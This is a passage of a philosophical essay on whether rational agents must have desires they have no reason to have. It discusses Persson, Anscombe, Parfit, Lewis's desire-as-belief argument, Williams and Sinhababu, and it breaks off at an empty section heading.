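The woman's reason for wanting the forest to survive is state-given, because it lies in the effects of her wanting it. Many philosophers think that such reasons are of the wrong kind. Persson argues that they are really reasons to want to *have* a desire. To support this, he asks which attitudes a person could form directly because she sees a consideration as justifying them. He models his argument on Pascal's wager. If God will reward believers after death, people have an excellent reason to want to believe in God. But the prospect of a reward can't lead them directly to believe, as apparent evidence of design could. They can only want to believe, and then go to mass and hope that belief follows.

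Something similar seems true of the woman. If she reflects that the forest is safer as long as she cares about it, she will naturally conclude that she wants to go on caring about it, which is a desire about her own state of mind. She can't conclude from the same reflection that she wants the forest to survive, since the reflection interests her only if she already wants that. On Persson's view, then, her original desire supports a second desire, for the first to continue, but doesn't support itself, and she may have no reason at all for the first.

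Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, whom Persson is answering, think that any reason to want to have a desire is also a reason to have it. They ask why the value of an attitude shouldn't be a reason for it, when the value of an action can be a reason for the action. Persson replies that people can usually act at will, but can't acquire desires at will. If a reason to want a desire were also a reason to have it, anyone with a strong enough reason to want a desire could easily form it, but "wishful wanting" is no easier than wishful thinking. He also doubts that it always makes sense to treat the first kind of reason as the second. If Crisp's demon demanded that you desire the mud only on Friday of next week, you would now have a reason to want to have that desire on Friday, but it is hard to say what reason you would now have to desire the mud.

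A defender of self-support might answer that the woman already has the desire, so she only needs a reason to keep it, whether or not she could produce it at will. But keeping a desire usually involves doing something, such as refusing a pill, and Persson can agree that she has a reason to do that. He can also point to what she would do if she felt her interest fading. In his example, a courtier who is afraid of enraging the queen avoids getting angry with her by not thinking about what she has done. The woman could do the reverse and spend more time in the forest looking at the trees. If her interest revived, it would be because of what the forest is like, and the usefulness of her caring about it would only explain why she went.

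Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe that any state-given reason can be reworded as an object-given one, which might dissolve this dispute. For example, "the woman's desire has good effects" becomes "the survival of the forest is such that desiring it has good effects." Persson accepts the rewording but denies that it changes anything, because having this sort of feature doesn't make a state of affairs good, just as it doesn't make the demon's mud good.

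Persson's argument is stronger, since a reason for an attitude should be one on which a person could hold it. If so, the forest's defender and the second runner, who loves the sport and happens to benefit, have reasons only to want to keep their desires. The first runner's reasons, by contrast, are both object-given, because one is a fact about running (it leads to fitness) and the other is a fact about fitness (it makes running possible). A critic could still say that she has two desires to run, with a reason to want running as a means but none to love it for itself. Whether her circle refutes the strict thesis then depends on whether she has one desire to run, with two sources, or two desires.

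### Can a desire create its own warrant?

Another objection is that self-support is too easy to get. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* argues that having a desire doesn't show that it is non-arbitrary, and gives the example of someone whose most urgent underived desire is to spend the evenings howling at the moon. It concludes that any standard that could justify such desires must be independent of the desires people actually have. The howler's desire can pass the same test as the forest defender's. If he wants to howl every evening, whatever he may later want, then having that desire makes him more likely to howl.

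One reply is that even a weak reason supports a desire, so the howler's desire could have some support and still be arbitrary compared with others. Kriegel (2013), in *Justifying Desires*, holds that merely having a desire gives someone a prima facie reason for action, which other considerations can defeat. On that view, the howler has some reason to howl. It is tempting to go further and say that he has a reason to want to howl, because wanting to howl makes him more likely to do it, just as buying a warm coat for the evenings would.

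Anyone who uses premise (2) to defend the thesis cannot easily resist this step by saying that desires cannot create reasons, because the proof relies on unsupported desires to give reasons for other desires. If the woman's concern for the forest gives her a reason to want to write to the company, because writing will help the forest, it is not obvious why the concern does not also give her a reason to have it, since having it helps the forest too. The defender has to use Persson's distinction and say that the concern gives her a reason only to want to go on being concerned.

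Opponents of desire-based views can object more simply. Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, reports Jonathan Dancy's view that the fact that someone desires a thing is never itself a normative reason. If Dancy is right, neither the howler nor the forest's defender gets a reason from their desires. Premise (2) can then be true only if nobody has a reason for any desire, and the proof no longer explains why the patient has a reason to want her medicine.

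Even if self-support is genuine, it works only for people who already have the desire. Suppose a logger wants the forest to be felled regardless of what he later comes to want. He has the same kind of reason to keep his desire as the woman has to keep hers. The argument gives someone with neither desire no reason to acquire one, or to prefer the woman's to the logger's.

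## Can facts about what is good give every desire a reason?

Hume's man had no answer when his questioner asked why he hates pain. On a value-based view, reasons come from what is worth wanting, whether or not anyone wants it, so he could have said that he hates pain because of what it is like. That is a fact about pain, not another desire, so the questioner can't then ask what reason he has to want it. If this is a good answer, premise (2) of the proof is false.

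Heathwood imagines a conversation in which A asks B why anyone should want, for its own sake, the thing that B ultimately wants. If all reasons come from desires, B can't answer that it would be a good thing. He must say that he wants it but there is no reason to want it. On a value-based view, B can say that there is reason to want it because of its nature. A may feel that B has only repeated himself. But desire-based philosophers must also stop explaining at some point. If A asked one of them why B's wanting something should count in favour of getting it, the philosopher might have no better answer than that it does.

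### Must we see some good in what we want?

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe suggested that anyone who thinks people can want just anything should try telling somebody that he wants a saucer of mud, and that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. She expected the listener to be baffled. Platts, in *The Object of Desire*, quotes her as calling it "fair nonsense" to say that one need not explain what is desirable about a thing because anything can be an object of desire. To understand the man, we need what she called a desirability characterization, a description of the mud that shows what he sees in it. We would understand him if, for example, a wasp had just stung him and he believed that mud soothes stings. Crisp's demon also demands a desire for a saucer of mud.

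Anscombe's argument has two premises. The first is that a person can want only what she sees as good in some way. The second is that what she sees in it must really be "one of the many forms of good", a phrase Bond (1981) quotes in *On Desiring the Desirable*. A man who wants mud because he thinks it soothes stings may be wrong about that, but he can't make sense of his desire by declaring muddiness good in itself.

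If both premises are true and a value-based view is right, a person can have a desire she has no reason to have only if she is wrong about what the thing she wants is like. An agent who knew all the relevant facts would therefore have a reason for everything she wanted, which would count against the thesis.

Platts explains how a desirability characterization can end the questions. Suppose someone wants water because her body needs it. A basic need, in his sense, is a need for something necessary to a thing's flourishing. It doesn't depend on desires, since even a plant has needs. Once we know that she needs water, we accept this as the answer to why she wants it and don't look for a further desire. Platts admits that people disagree about what makes a human life flourish, but he doesn't think this shows there is no fact of the matter.

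A defender of the thesis can reply that Anscombe's experiment tests what a listener can understand, not what a speaker can want. If the man took a saucer to the pond every morning and was upset when the pond froze, we would have good evidence that he wanted mud, even if we were baffled by it. Anscombe might say that he must enjoy having the mud, and that pleasure is a form of good. But if any sign that he wants it also counts as a sign that he sees some good in it, her first premise no longer rules anything out.

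Platts thinks Anscombe's condition is too strict. He imagines an outsider who joins in the life of a foreign community and finds himself moved to share in its rituals, such as polishing the car on a Sunday morning, before he can say what is good about them. In more familiar cases, a travelling husband kisses a photograph of his wife before he goes to sleep, and someone who has stormed out of a quarrel continues it alone. Platts thinks these people can see what they do as desirable without being able to say how. This preserves the idea that desires involve an impression of something good, but makes it hard to test, because a person's own account of what she wants no longer settles whether she has that impression.

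Scanlon similarly holds, in the *Précis of what we owe to each other*, that desiring a thing involves seeing something as a reason. Chang, in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, discusses Scanlon's example of a man who wants a new computer. Its features keep striking him as reasons to buy it, although he believes he has no reason to because his old one works perfectly well. Scanlon asks how a tendency to judge that you have a reason to do something could give you a reason to do it when you believe you have none. If the man does have a reason, it is that he would enjoy the computer or write his papers faster on it.

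The example also shows that an agent can know the facts and still have desires it has no reason to have. The man knows he doesn't need the computer but still wants it, much as two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. So on Scanlon's account, an agent with a reason for every desire would have to be both well informed and free of such illusions. That would be very difficult for a person, but it seems possible.

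Other philosophers doubt that desires always involve even an apparent reason. Joseph Raz thinks a desire can last only as long as the person believes its object is good in some way, and he classes everything else as an urge that comes over us from outside. Chang finds this division too crude. A diabetic who doesn't like chocolate cake, and who knows that one bite would kill him, might still want a piece. A teenager might want to skip school because she thinks she has no reason to. Chang herself sometimes wants to turn a cartwheel while walking along the pavement. None of these is a compulsion. Chang thinks they all involve a felt attraction, which need not come with any belief about reasons or any tendency to form one.

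Young children also pose a problem for Scanlon. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and What it's Rational to Do*, describes a little girl, Uma, who wants the ice cream at a restaurant. Uma may not have the concept of a reason, which she would need for a consideration to appear to her *as a reason*. Yet her desire seems to make her choice of ice cream sensible in much the way an adult's would. If Chang and Shaw are right, Anscombe's first premise is false as a claim about all desires, and the short argument against the thesis fails. But a value-based philosopher can still reject the thesis without the premise being true of all desires, as long as there is an agent who happens to have no desires like the diabetic's.

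### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and gets nothing from having the radios on. Quinn argued that if desires were just dispositions to act, this man would want the radios to be on, and that if such desires gave people reasons, he would have some reason to turn them on. It seems clear that he has none. Chang compares his state to a drinks machine's, which dispenses a can when somebody puts in a dollar but has no reason to.

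Fehige would accept Quinn's conclusion about mere dispositions, since he too thinks a tendency to do something is no reason to do it. To argue against his view, we would have to change the example. Suppose the man is delighted by the thought of radios playing in empty rooms, and a silent one makes him miserable. Then it is much less clear that he has no reason to turn them on. Value-based and desire-based philosophers will both expect him to turn the radios on, but the former will say that his reason is the delight or the relief, and the latter that it is how much he cares.

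Quinn's case does not show that every desire could have a reason. If a disposition is enough for a desire, the man in the original version has a desire that he has no reason to have, as the thesis says every rational agent does. The case may instead show that an unsupported desire cannot pass on a justification it lacks. Heathwood considers a more general argument for this. If a reason rests ultimately on a desire, there can be no reason for that desire, because otherwise the first reason would rest on something further. The desire is then arbitrary, and an arbitrary state has no authority over what anyone should do. Parfit similarly objects that desire-based theories are "built on sand".

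Defenders of the thesis use the regress to argue from premise (2) that we have no reason to have some of our desires. Heathwood uses the same regress to argue that, because such desires are arbitrary, premise (2) must be false if anyone has any reasons at all. This argument assumes that a desire we have no reason to have cannot give us reasons, which Hubin rejects.

### Future agony

Parfit's argument from agony, in *On What Matters* (2011), does not rely on that assumption. He imagines a man who knows that some future event will put him in agony. Even after thinking carefully about all the relevant facts, the man has no desire to avoid it, and the agony would not frustrate any other desire he has. Parfit argues as follows:

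1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony.
2. If all reasons depended on desires, this man would have no such reason.
3. So not all reasons depend on desires.

An earlier example of Parfit's, which Heathwood quotes, is less extreme. A smoker doesn't care about her more distant future, and still wouldn't after informed deliberation. If she gets lung cancer, she will have many strong desires that her illness frustrates. Parfit thinks that on a desire-based view, these future desires give her no reason to stop smoking now, because she doesn't have them yet.

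One reply is that the man in the first example could not exist. On Fehige's account, fully picturing agony is itself unpleasant, so anyone who pictured it fully would want to avoid it. This reply depends on a very strong claim about what imagination does, and someone like Parfit's smoker seems quite possible. A few philosophers will say instead that the man has no reason to avoid agony, but this is hard to believe while thinking about what agony is like.

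The best reply for desire-based philosophers is that future desires can count too. While the man is in agony, he will desperately want it to stop, and perhaps this gives him a reason now. Parfit says that anyone who appeals to future desires has adopted a value-based view. Heathwood reports that David Sobel finds this terminology questionable, since the reason still comes from one of the agent's own desires.

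Heathwood agrees with Parfit, citing four popular arguments for desire-based views. One is Bernard Williams's argument that a reason must be capable of explaining what a person does, and another is that a reason must be capable of motivating her. Williams also suggested that saying a person has a reason to do something can only mean that she would be motivated to do it if she deliberated well. Finally, many philosophers hope to reduce reasons to something natural, and a desire's motivating force looks like a better candidate than a motivationally inert fact, such as that an act would lead to knowledge. All four arguments connect a person's reasons with what motivates her now, or would motivate her after deliberation. The smoker's future wish to breathe easily doesn't motivate her, so a philosopher who counts it as a source of reasons can't use these arguments to support the view.

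That is right about Williams, but Fehige argues from welfare, which includes how a person's later life goes. He therefore has his own reason to count future desires, though doing so weakens the proof.

Value-based philosophers face problems too. They think that a bystander has a reason to save a drowning child even if he doesn't care about the child and nothing could make him care. Williams would ask what this adds to saying that he is callous. Parfit thinks that claims about reasons neither describe natural facts nor express attitudes, and he admits that philosophers who share this view have no helpful account of what such claims mean. Still, most people are more confident that agony gives them a reason to avoid it than they are of any theory about what "reason" means. If the agony argument works, there is a reason for at least one underived desire, the desire to avoid future agony.

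### Likings, appetites and whims

Parfit's view of likings makes it hard to claim that every human desire has a reason, because he denies that people who dislike a sensation they are feeling are responding to a reason. A patient whose knee will hurt tomorrow has a reason to want to avoid the pain, because she will intensely dislike the sensation. But when she feels it, she has no reason for disliking it. If this dislike is a desire, she has a desire without a reason for as long as her knee hurts, even though she is right to want the pain to end.

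We might avoid this by saying that the badness of pain lies in the sensation, not in her attitude to it, so that her dislike is a response to something bad. Heathwood gives two reasons to doubt this. Many people can't bear the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard, but others don't mind it. If the unpleasantness were in the sound, the people who don't mind it would be making a mistake, which is hard to believe. And a perfume that smells lovely at first can become sickening after an hour, sometimes without smelling any different. The change is that we no longer want to be smelling it.

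Another response is to deny that liking and disliking are desires. In 2001 Parfit explained pleasure in terms of desire, but he later preferred to explain it in terms of liking. Heathwood thinks that this only postpones the problem. A person can't like an experience without being aware of it, though she can want one that she isn't having. This suggests that liking is a compound of awareness and something else, which is most naturally taken to be desire. The argument isn't conclusive, because liking could require awareness without containing it as a part. But if Heathwood is right, anyone who ever enjoys or suffers a sensation has a desire of the kind that Parfit says is not a response to reasons.

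Matters of taste raise similar questions. If you order chocolate ice cream rather than vanilla and someone asks you to justify your choice, the natural answer is that you wanted chocolate, which seems to make a desire the source of a reason. Value-based philosophers can reply that your reason was that you would enjoy the chocolate more. On Heathwood's theory, though, enjoying the chocolate consists partly in wanting to be having that taste while you are having it. He argues that your reason still comes from the enjoyment and not from the desire, because the desire is only one component of the enjoyment and is still in the future when you order. This may save the value-based view of why you should order chocolate, but it doesn't give you a reason to want the taste while you are eating. It is hard to think of such a reason that applies to you and not to someone who prefers vanilla.

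Hunger and thirst differ from tastes because something normally counts in favor of having them. Shaw includes them among what he calls basic desires, which arise without any decision, move us to act, and have objects we want for their own sake. He suggests that these desires make us sensitive to our reasons because of their biological function. Hunger usually comes when the body needs food, and that need is a reason to eat. If Shaw is right, Parfit may be wrong to say that hunger can't be a response to a reason, and there may be a reason for the patient's appetite for her dinner even when she hasn't thought of one.

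But an appetite can outlast the reason for it. In Shaw's example, Tom loves chocolate and sees a cake with a thick chocolate coating and a dry sponge. Before he can eat any, a scientist alters him so that contact with chocolate will cause him pain and cancel any pleasure. Tom believes the scientist and now thinks the coating counts against eating the cake, but he still feels inclined to eat the cake when he looks at it.

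Shaw uses Tom's case against Alex Gregory, who holds that desiring to do something just is believing that one has a normative reason to do it. Tom has lost the belief, so Gregory must deny that he still has the desire. Gregory says that a heroin addict who sees no reason to take the drug has a mere drive or compulsion. Shaw replies that Tom isn't an addict, and that the only ground for not calling his inclination a desire is that it doesn't fit Gregory's theory. This seems right, because Tom's desire to eat the cake is as ordinary as the one he had a minute earlier, and nothing now counts in favour of it.

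Whims are the hardest of these cases for a value-based view. Chang argues that simply feeling like doing something can give a person a reason to do it. If she is right, feeling like turning a cartwheel can be a reason to turn one, which favours a hybrid of the desire-based and value-based views. But this doesn't give anyone a reason to feel like turning a cartwheel in the first place. Sometimes there is one, because cartwheels are fun. If someone felt like turning one without expecting to enjoy it or seeing anything else good about it, she would have no reason for her whim, though it might still be perfectly reasonable to act on it.

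A person can have no reason to prefer one thing to another and still have a reason to want each. Scanlon points out that many ways to spend a life are worthwhile, and that a person has good reason to choose only among those that appeal to her. A student drawn to philosophy may have no reason to prefer it to medicine, but she still has a reason to want to do philosophy, because it is worth doing. The thesis is about desires that have nothing in their favour. An agent could always choose arbitrarily between equally good things and still have a reason for everything it wanted.

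Every human being very likely has some desires that no reason supports, arising from tastes, whims or misfiring appetites. Value-based philosophers can accept this. But the thesis is about every possible rational agent, and nothing in the idea of deliberating and adjusting one's intentions requires a body like ours. A rational agent could have no sensations, appetites or whims, and want only for sick people to recover and for certain questions in mathematics to have answers. If those things are worth wanting for their own sake, this agent has a reason for all its desires.

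To rule out an agent who has a reason for every desire, a defender of the thesis has to show that agency requires some attitude the agent has no reason to have. Fehige's account of desire implies that a being wants only what it would be pleased to imagine, and so that anything with desires has likings. The thesis would follow if no liking were ever a response to a reason. But Parfit claims this only about likings for one's own present sensations. Being glad at the thought that a sick child will recover is different, because it seems a fitting response to her recovery. Someone who was glad that she would die could be criticized for it in a way that someone who dislikes the taste of syrup could not.

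### Could an agent's desires follow its beliefs about what is good?

An agent with a reason for every desire would presumably want things because it believed they were good. Some philosophers have doubted that this is coherent. David Lewis, in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in 1999), begins with an example in which you vote on which of two candidates your department should hire. Neiss is an affable old friend, while Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, so a belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis answers that you must also have a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, which moves you without enthusiasm. He then tries to prove that such a desire cannot be a belief about what is good.

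Write P for an agent's degrees of belief, V(A) for how much it wants *A* to be true, and A° for the proposition that *A* is good. Lewis's target, which he calls the desire-as-belief thesis, is that for every rational agent and every *A*:

- V(A) = P(A°)

He combines this with a standard principle of decision theory. Let *w* range over complete ways the world could be, and let *u*(*w*) be how much the agent values each of them. Then:

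- V(A) = Σ P(w | A) *u*(w)

How much you want *A* depends on how good, by your own standards, you expect things to be if *A* is true. Lewis assumes that new information changes P but not *u*.

For example, suppose the patient thinks there is a 50% chance that her clinic will move to the coast and a 50% chance that the move would be good, and she takes the two questions to be independent. A nurse who knows both answers tells her only that the clinic will move, or that the move would be good, or both.

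| Case | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic moves, and the move is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The clinic moves, and the move is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The clinic stays, but a move would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The clinic stays, and a move would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the nurse spoke, P(A°) was 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so by the desire-as-belief thesis V(A) was also 1/2. Afterwards P(A°) is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. But the sum that gives V(A) involves only the cases in which the clinic moves. The nurse's news excludes neither of those cases and leaves them equally likely, so V(A) is still 1/2. The news has strengthened the patient's belief that the move would be good without strengthening her desire for it, so V(A) no longer equals P(A°), although she has done nothing irrational.

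The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Learning *A* never changes V(A), because V(A) is already calculated on the supposition that *A* is true, but it changes P(A°) to P(A° | A). The equation can therefore still hold after *A* is learned only if *A* and A° are independent. If they are, learning that at least one of them is true will make the equation false, provided that all four combinations of their truth and falsity had some probability beforehand. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, add that weakening the requirement to near equality or proportionality doesn't help, since such news can make the two quantities differ greatly.

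The simplest reply is that the equation connects desire with goodness in the wrong way. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person wants things to an extent equal to their *expected* goodness, and shows that this is consistent with decision theory. His proposal follows if we let *u*(*w*) be how good the person takes *w* to be. In the example, suppose we count an outcome in which the clinic moves as 1 if the move is good and 0 if it isn't. Then V(A) is the probability that the move is good given that it happens, which is 1/2 both before and after the nurse speaks. The patient's desires still depend entirely on her beliefs about what is good, but the relevant beliefs are conditional on the move.

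Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reports that Lewis considered a view like this, V(A) = P(G | A), where *G* is the proposition that something objectively good happens, and called it "comparatively simple and unproblematic". Lewis objected that the view makes all rational agents pursue the same ultimate good, which he thought went further than most of his opponents wanted to go, but he did not object to its consistency. An opponent of the thesis need not mind this result, because if there are facts about what is good for its own sake, it would be no surprise if agents who knew them wanted the same things.

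J. Robert G. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, points out that Broome's proposal lets only judgements about complete outcomes determine desires, whereas we also expect somebody who believes that giving this money to charity would be good to be moved by that belief. Other replies try to keep the original equation. Byrne and Hájek suggest in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) that it may survive if we measure desire by what an act would cause instead of what it would be evidence for. Williams argues that Lewis's problem comes back on several ways of making this precise.

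Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, trace the problem to the nurse's news, which mixes a factual question, whether the clinic will move, with an evaluative one, whether that would be good. They separate the two by treating each possible world as a pair, made up of all its non-evaluative facts and all its evaluative ones, and by assuming that the probability of the pair is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Purely factual news then never changes what an agent believes about value. If *A* is factual and A° purely evaluative, the equation holds before and after any such news.

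However, people do receive mixed news. If the patient trusts the clinic's managers, simply learning that the clinic is moving will make her more confident that the move is good. Bradley and List think that in such cases we should give up Lewis's assumption that learning *A* leaves the desire for *A* unchanged. Their example is an athlete who is poor at sprinting and good at the high jump, and who would therefore like athletic merit to depend mostly on jumping. If she learned that she was going to run a fast 100 metres, she might start to wish that merit depended on sprinting. The example makes it plausible that learning facts can change what we want to be valuable, but it is less clear that learning them should change what we want a clinic to do.

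Hájek and Pettit notice that Lewis keeps the meaning of "*A* is good" fixed while the agent's beliefs change. If "good" meant something like "I approve of it", the proposition A° could change with the agent's state of mind, and the proof would fail. But this is a poor defence for someone who rejects the thesis on value-based grounds. If the patient's belief that the move is good is only a belief about her own approval, she can't use it to judge whether there is any reason to approve. Hájek and Pettit also suggest that the *right* option might be the one that maximises expected goodness by the agent's own estimate. This suits a value-based view better, because different agents can then make different estimates of the same thing.

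Campbell argues that the proof begs the question. If desire-as-belief is true, he says, the probability that *A* is good must always equal the probability that something good happens given *A*, so it was a mistake to give A° an independent share of probability in the table. He recognises that Lewis had a separate argument, from work on conditionals, that no proposition could behave this way, but he regards that argument as controversial.

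Gregory's view that desires are beliefs about reasons is not quite Lewis's target either. Someone can be certain that she has a reason to do something but want to do it only slightly, because the reason is weak. So a defender of the view might say that the strength of a desire corresponds to how strong the person believes her reason to be, not how confident she is that she has one. This isn't enough by itself because, as Williams explains, Lewis extended his result to degrees of goodness. If the strength of the desire has to match the expected strength of the reason, either the expectation must be conditional on *A*, as in Broome's proposal, or Gregory must find another fault in the proof.

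Even if Lewis's proof is sound, it doesn't settle the thesis. The proof is about how strongly an agent wants something compared with how confident it is that the thing is good, while the thesis is about whether the agent has any reason to want the thing at all. The patient could have a good reason to want the clinic to move and still want it a little too much or too little. The consistency of Broome's proposal also doesn't show that anything is worth wanting for its own sake, since an agent could follow its beliefs about the good perfectly even if all of them were false. If some such beliefs can be true, an agent that knew what was good and wanted things accordingly would have a reason for each of its desires, unless being an agent requires it to have some further desire.

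## Why can deliberation not reach all of an agent's desires at once?

When someone decides whether to go on wanting one thing, she seems to rely on other desires that she isn't questioning. This limit on deliberation doesn't show that every rational agent has a desire it has no reason to have, though it can make that thesis look obvious. A person can have a reason for a desire she has never thought about, so an agent might have a reason for everything it wanted and be unable to confirm this.

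### Where deliberation starts

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that we deliberate "not about ends but about means". A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They assume the end and consider how to attain it. A doctor can wonder whether to give up medicine, but then he isn't deliberating as a doctor, and he will be assuming some other end, such as seeing more of his family.

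Scholars disagree about how much Aristotle meant to exclude. The Greek phrase translated as "means" refers more literally to things "towards" an end, which can include its parts as well as its causes. A doctor who asks what health would mean for a ninety-year-old woman with a bad knee is thinking about what contributes to health in this wider sense, and the answer partly settles what the doctor is aiming at. On either translation, each deliberation assumes an end. But Aristotle doesn't say in this passage that every deliberation assumes the same end, or that we have no reason to want the ends we assume.

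Bernard Williams gives a modern version of the claim in *Internal and external reasons*. He uses the term "subjective motivational set", or *S*, for everything in a person that can move her to act. *S* includes her desires in the everyday sense, as well as her loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction. Williams thinks she has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from what *S* already contains.

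Williams thinks *S* can change. A person who works out which of several means would be cheapest or most pleasant is already using more than one desire. She can also arrange to satisfy two competing desires one after the other, or decide which matters more to her. If she wants an entertaining evening, she can decide what would make one entertaining, which Williams calls finding a constitutive solution. Imagination can add a desire to *S* or remove one. The patient might want an operation on her knee until she pictures the months on crutches.

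All of these processes need something in *S* to work on. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James, whose family insists that he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his *S* would lead him to enlist. Williams argues that his family could be right that he has a reason to enlist only if he could reach the motivation by deliberating correctly, whatever he wanted to begin with. But then he has no motivation "to deliberate from". If he had one, his reason would depend on his *S* after all.

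Someone might reply that any rational agent is disposed to do what he believes he has reason to do, so Owen need only come to believe his family. Williams answers that this assumes Owen already understands the family's claim, when its meaning is what Williams wanted explained. Parfit would reject the demand for an explanation, because he thinks nobody can explain the idea of a reason in other terms.

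David Velleman accepts only part of Williams's argument. In a passage Clark quotes, Velleman grants that deliberation can take an agent "only from motive to motive" but denies that reasons must therefore depend on something subjective in the agent's psychology. A motive from which someone starts deliberating need not be peculiar to her, and she may have reasons for it. For example, the patient's loyalty to her sister may be part of her *S*, and she may never have deliberated about it, but her sister may have given her excellent reasons to be loyal.

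### Can beliefs alone lead to a new desire?

Sinhababu (2008) argues in *A Treatise of Humean Nature* that reasoning can create, remove, strengthen or weaken a person's desires only if at least one desire is among its premises. He calls this principle "Desire Out? Desire In!". Reasoning from facts about inflammation, however many, will not make the patient want a drug unless she already wants something the drug would help to bring about. The principle doesn't apply to changes in desire that happen without reasoning, such as those an illness or a blow to the head might cause.

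Not all Humeans accept this. Michael Smith agreed in *The Moral Problem* that every action comes from a desire and a belief. But on his coherence account, believing that a new desire would unify an agent's other desires can be enough to produce it, with no desire among the premises. Sinhababu objects that if beliefs could produce desires this way, reason would be much more than the slave of the passions that Hume said it was.

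Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) is the classic reply to views like Sinhababu's. According to MacIntosh's *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (2001), Nagel agrees that all action arises from desire, but he distinguishes desires that simply come over us from "motivated" desires, which we have because we recognise a reason. Hunger is of the first kind, since lack of food causes it and nobody becomes hungry on the basis of a reason. If a hungry man finds his refrigerator empty and decides to go shopping, his desire to shop is motivated.

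So far, a Humean can agree, because the man's desire to shop derives from his hunger. Nagel also holds that a motivated desire need not derive from any other desire. If the patient realises that her knee will hurt next month, she may see that she will then have a reason to want relief, and this may lead her to now want to prevent the pain. If she books an appointment, we can truly say that she wants to avoid next month's pain. But on Nagel's account, she has that desire because she recognised a reason, and she didn't already have it to reason from.

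A Humean will say that the patient already had a standing desire to avoid future pain. It is hard to tell which of these explanations is right, because a standing desire may have no noticeable effect until it becomes relevant. Stephen Darwall tried to give a clearer case by describing Roberta, a student from a comfortable background who sees a film about the hardships of textile workers, is dismayed, and decides to support a boycott. Darwall thought she needn't have had any earlier desire that the boycott would serve.

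Sinhababu replies that an existing desire better explains the emotions in such cases. On his account, desires cause displeasure when we vividly imagine them being frustrated. If Roberta already wanted people not to suffer, that desire explains both why the film upset her and why she joined the boycott. If she acquired the desire only after the film, we need a separate explanation of why she was upset. This favours Sinhababu's account, but Darwall could say that Roberta had only a capacity to be moved by other people's suffering once she saw it clearly. If every capacity to acquire a desire counts as a desire, Sinhababu's principle is true only because he uses "desire" so broadly.

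Even if the principle is true, it can't establish the thesis. Sinhababu claims only that it is contingently true, whereas the thesis is about every possible rational agent. More importantly, the principle is about how reasoning changes desires, not about which desires have reasons. Sinhababu considers a stronger formulation by Ralph Wedgwood, on which all motivation ultimately comes from unmotivated desires that rationality doesn't require anyone to have. He rejects it because a theory of what moves people shouldn't depend on what rationality requires of them. If rationality required everyone to want pleasure, that desire could still move them. Similarly, the patient might have a reason to want to be free of pain even if she couldn't reason her way to that desire without already having it.

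Nagel's view doesn't refute the thesis either. He allows that many desires simply come over us. Some desires do result from recognising reasons, but this doesn't show that an agent could have only such desires.

### What goes on in the background

People usually don't deliberate about the desires they deliberate from. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Backgrounding Desire* (1990) that a desire can help explain a decision without figuring in the agent's thoughts about what to do. When the patient decides whether to take her medicine, she thinks about her knee and about nausea. Her desire for health is in the background and explains why these matter to her. Fehige mentions a plumber who isn't thinking about his children while he repairs a dripping tap, although he is doing it partly to pay their college fees.

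People sometimes think about a desire itself. A man who can't concentrate because he wants a cigarette might decide to smoke one so he can get on with his work. He is treating his craving as a fact about himself that he has to deal with, as he would a noise in the next room. While he does this, his desire to finish his work is in the background. If he then asks whether the work is worth finishing, another desire will be in the background, perhaps his wish to be promoted.

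This helps to explain why people overlook what they take for granted. It also makes Sinhababu's principle more plausible than it may sound, because a desire can be a premise of someone's reasoning without her ever thinking that she has it.

### Deliberating about whether to deliberate

Some philosophers have thought that acting for a reason always involves deliberation. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that this leads to a regress. Suppose that:

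1. Anyone who acts for a reason has first deliberated about whether to act in that way.
2. Deliberating is itself something that people do for reasons.

The patient deliberates about her medicine because the side effects worry her, so she is deliberating for a reason. By (1), she must already have deliberated about whether to deliberate. But she did that for a reason too, so she must have deliberated about it earlier still, and she could never have begun. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that (1) is false. People must be able to think and act for reasons without first deliberating, and once we accept that they sometimes do, we can see that they do it constantly.

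Peter Railton raises a similar problem for Christine Korsgaard, who thinks that a person acts for a reason only if she is moved by her own recognition that something is a reason. Otherwise, Korsgaard says, the person's beliefs and desires merely operate in her, as they would if someone had conditioned her to respond to them. Railton points out that the recognition might also have just happened to her. If it counts as hers only once she recognises that it was justified, she will need a third recognition to make the second one hers, and so on.

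A review of Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls their regress argument "somewhat inconclusive" because opponents have several defences left. For example, opponents could reject (2) and say that deliberation often begins by itself, when a problem catches our attention. But then acting for a reason would depend on something we don't do for a reason, which is an odd thing for an admirer of deliberation to accept. Opponents could also weaken (1) and require only that the person would approve of her action if she deliberated. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that appealing to merely possible deliberation runs into related difficulties.

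If the regress argument succeeds, it shows that we do some things for reasons without deliberating first. It doesn't show that we have no reason to have the desires involved. It makes it seem more likely that we do have such reasons, since it implies that people respond to reasons they haven't stopped to consider. If the patient shifts her weight off her sore knee while talking to a friend, she has a reason to do it, and to want to, whether or not she thinks about it.

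### Monday and Tuesday

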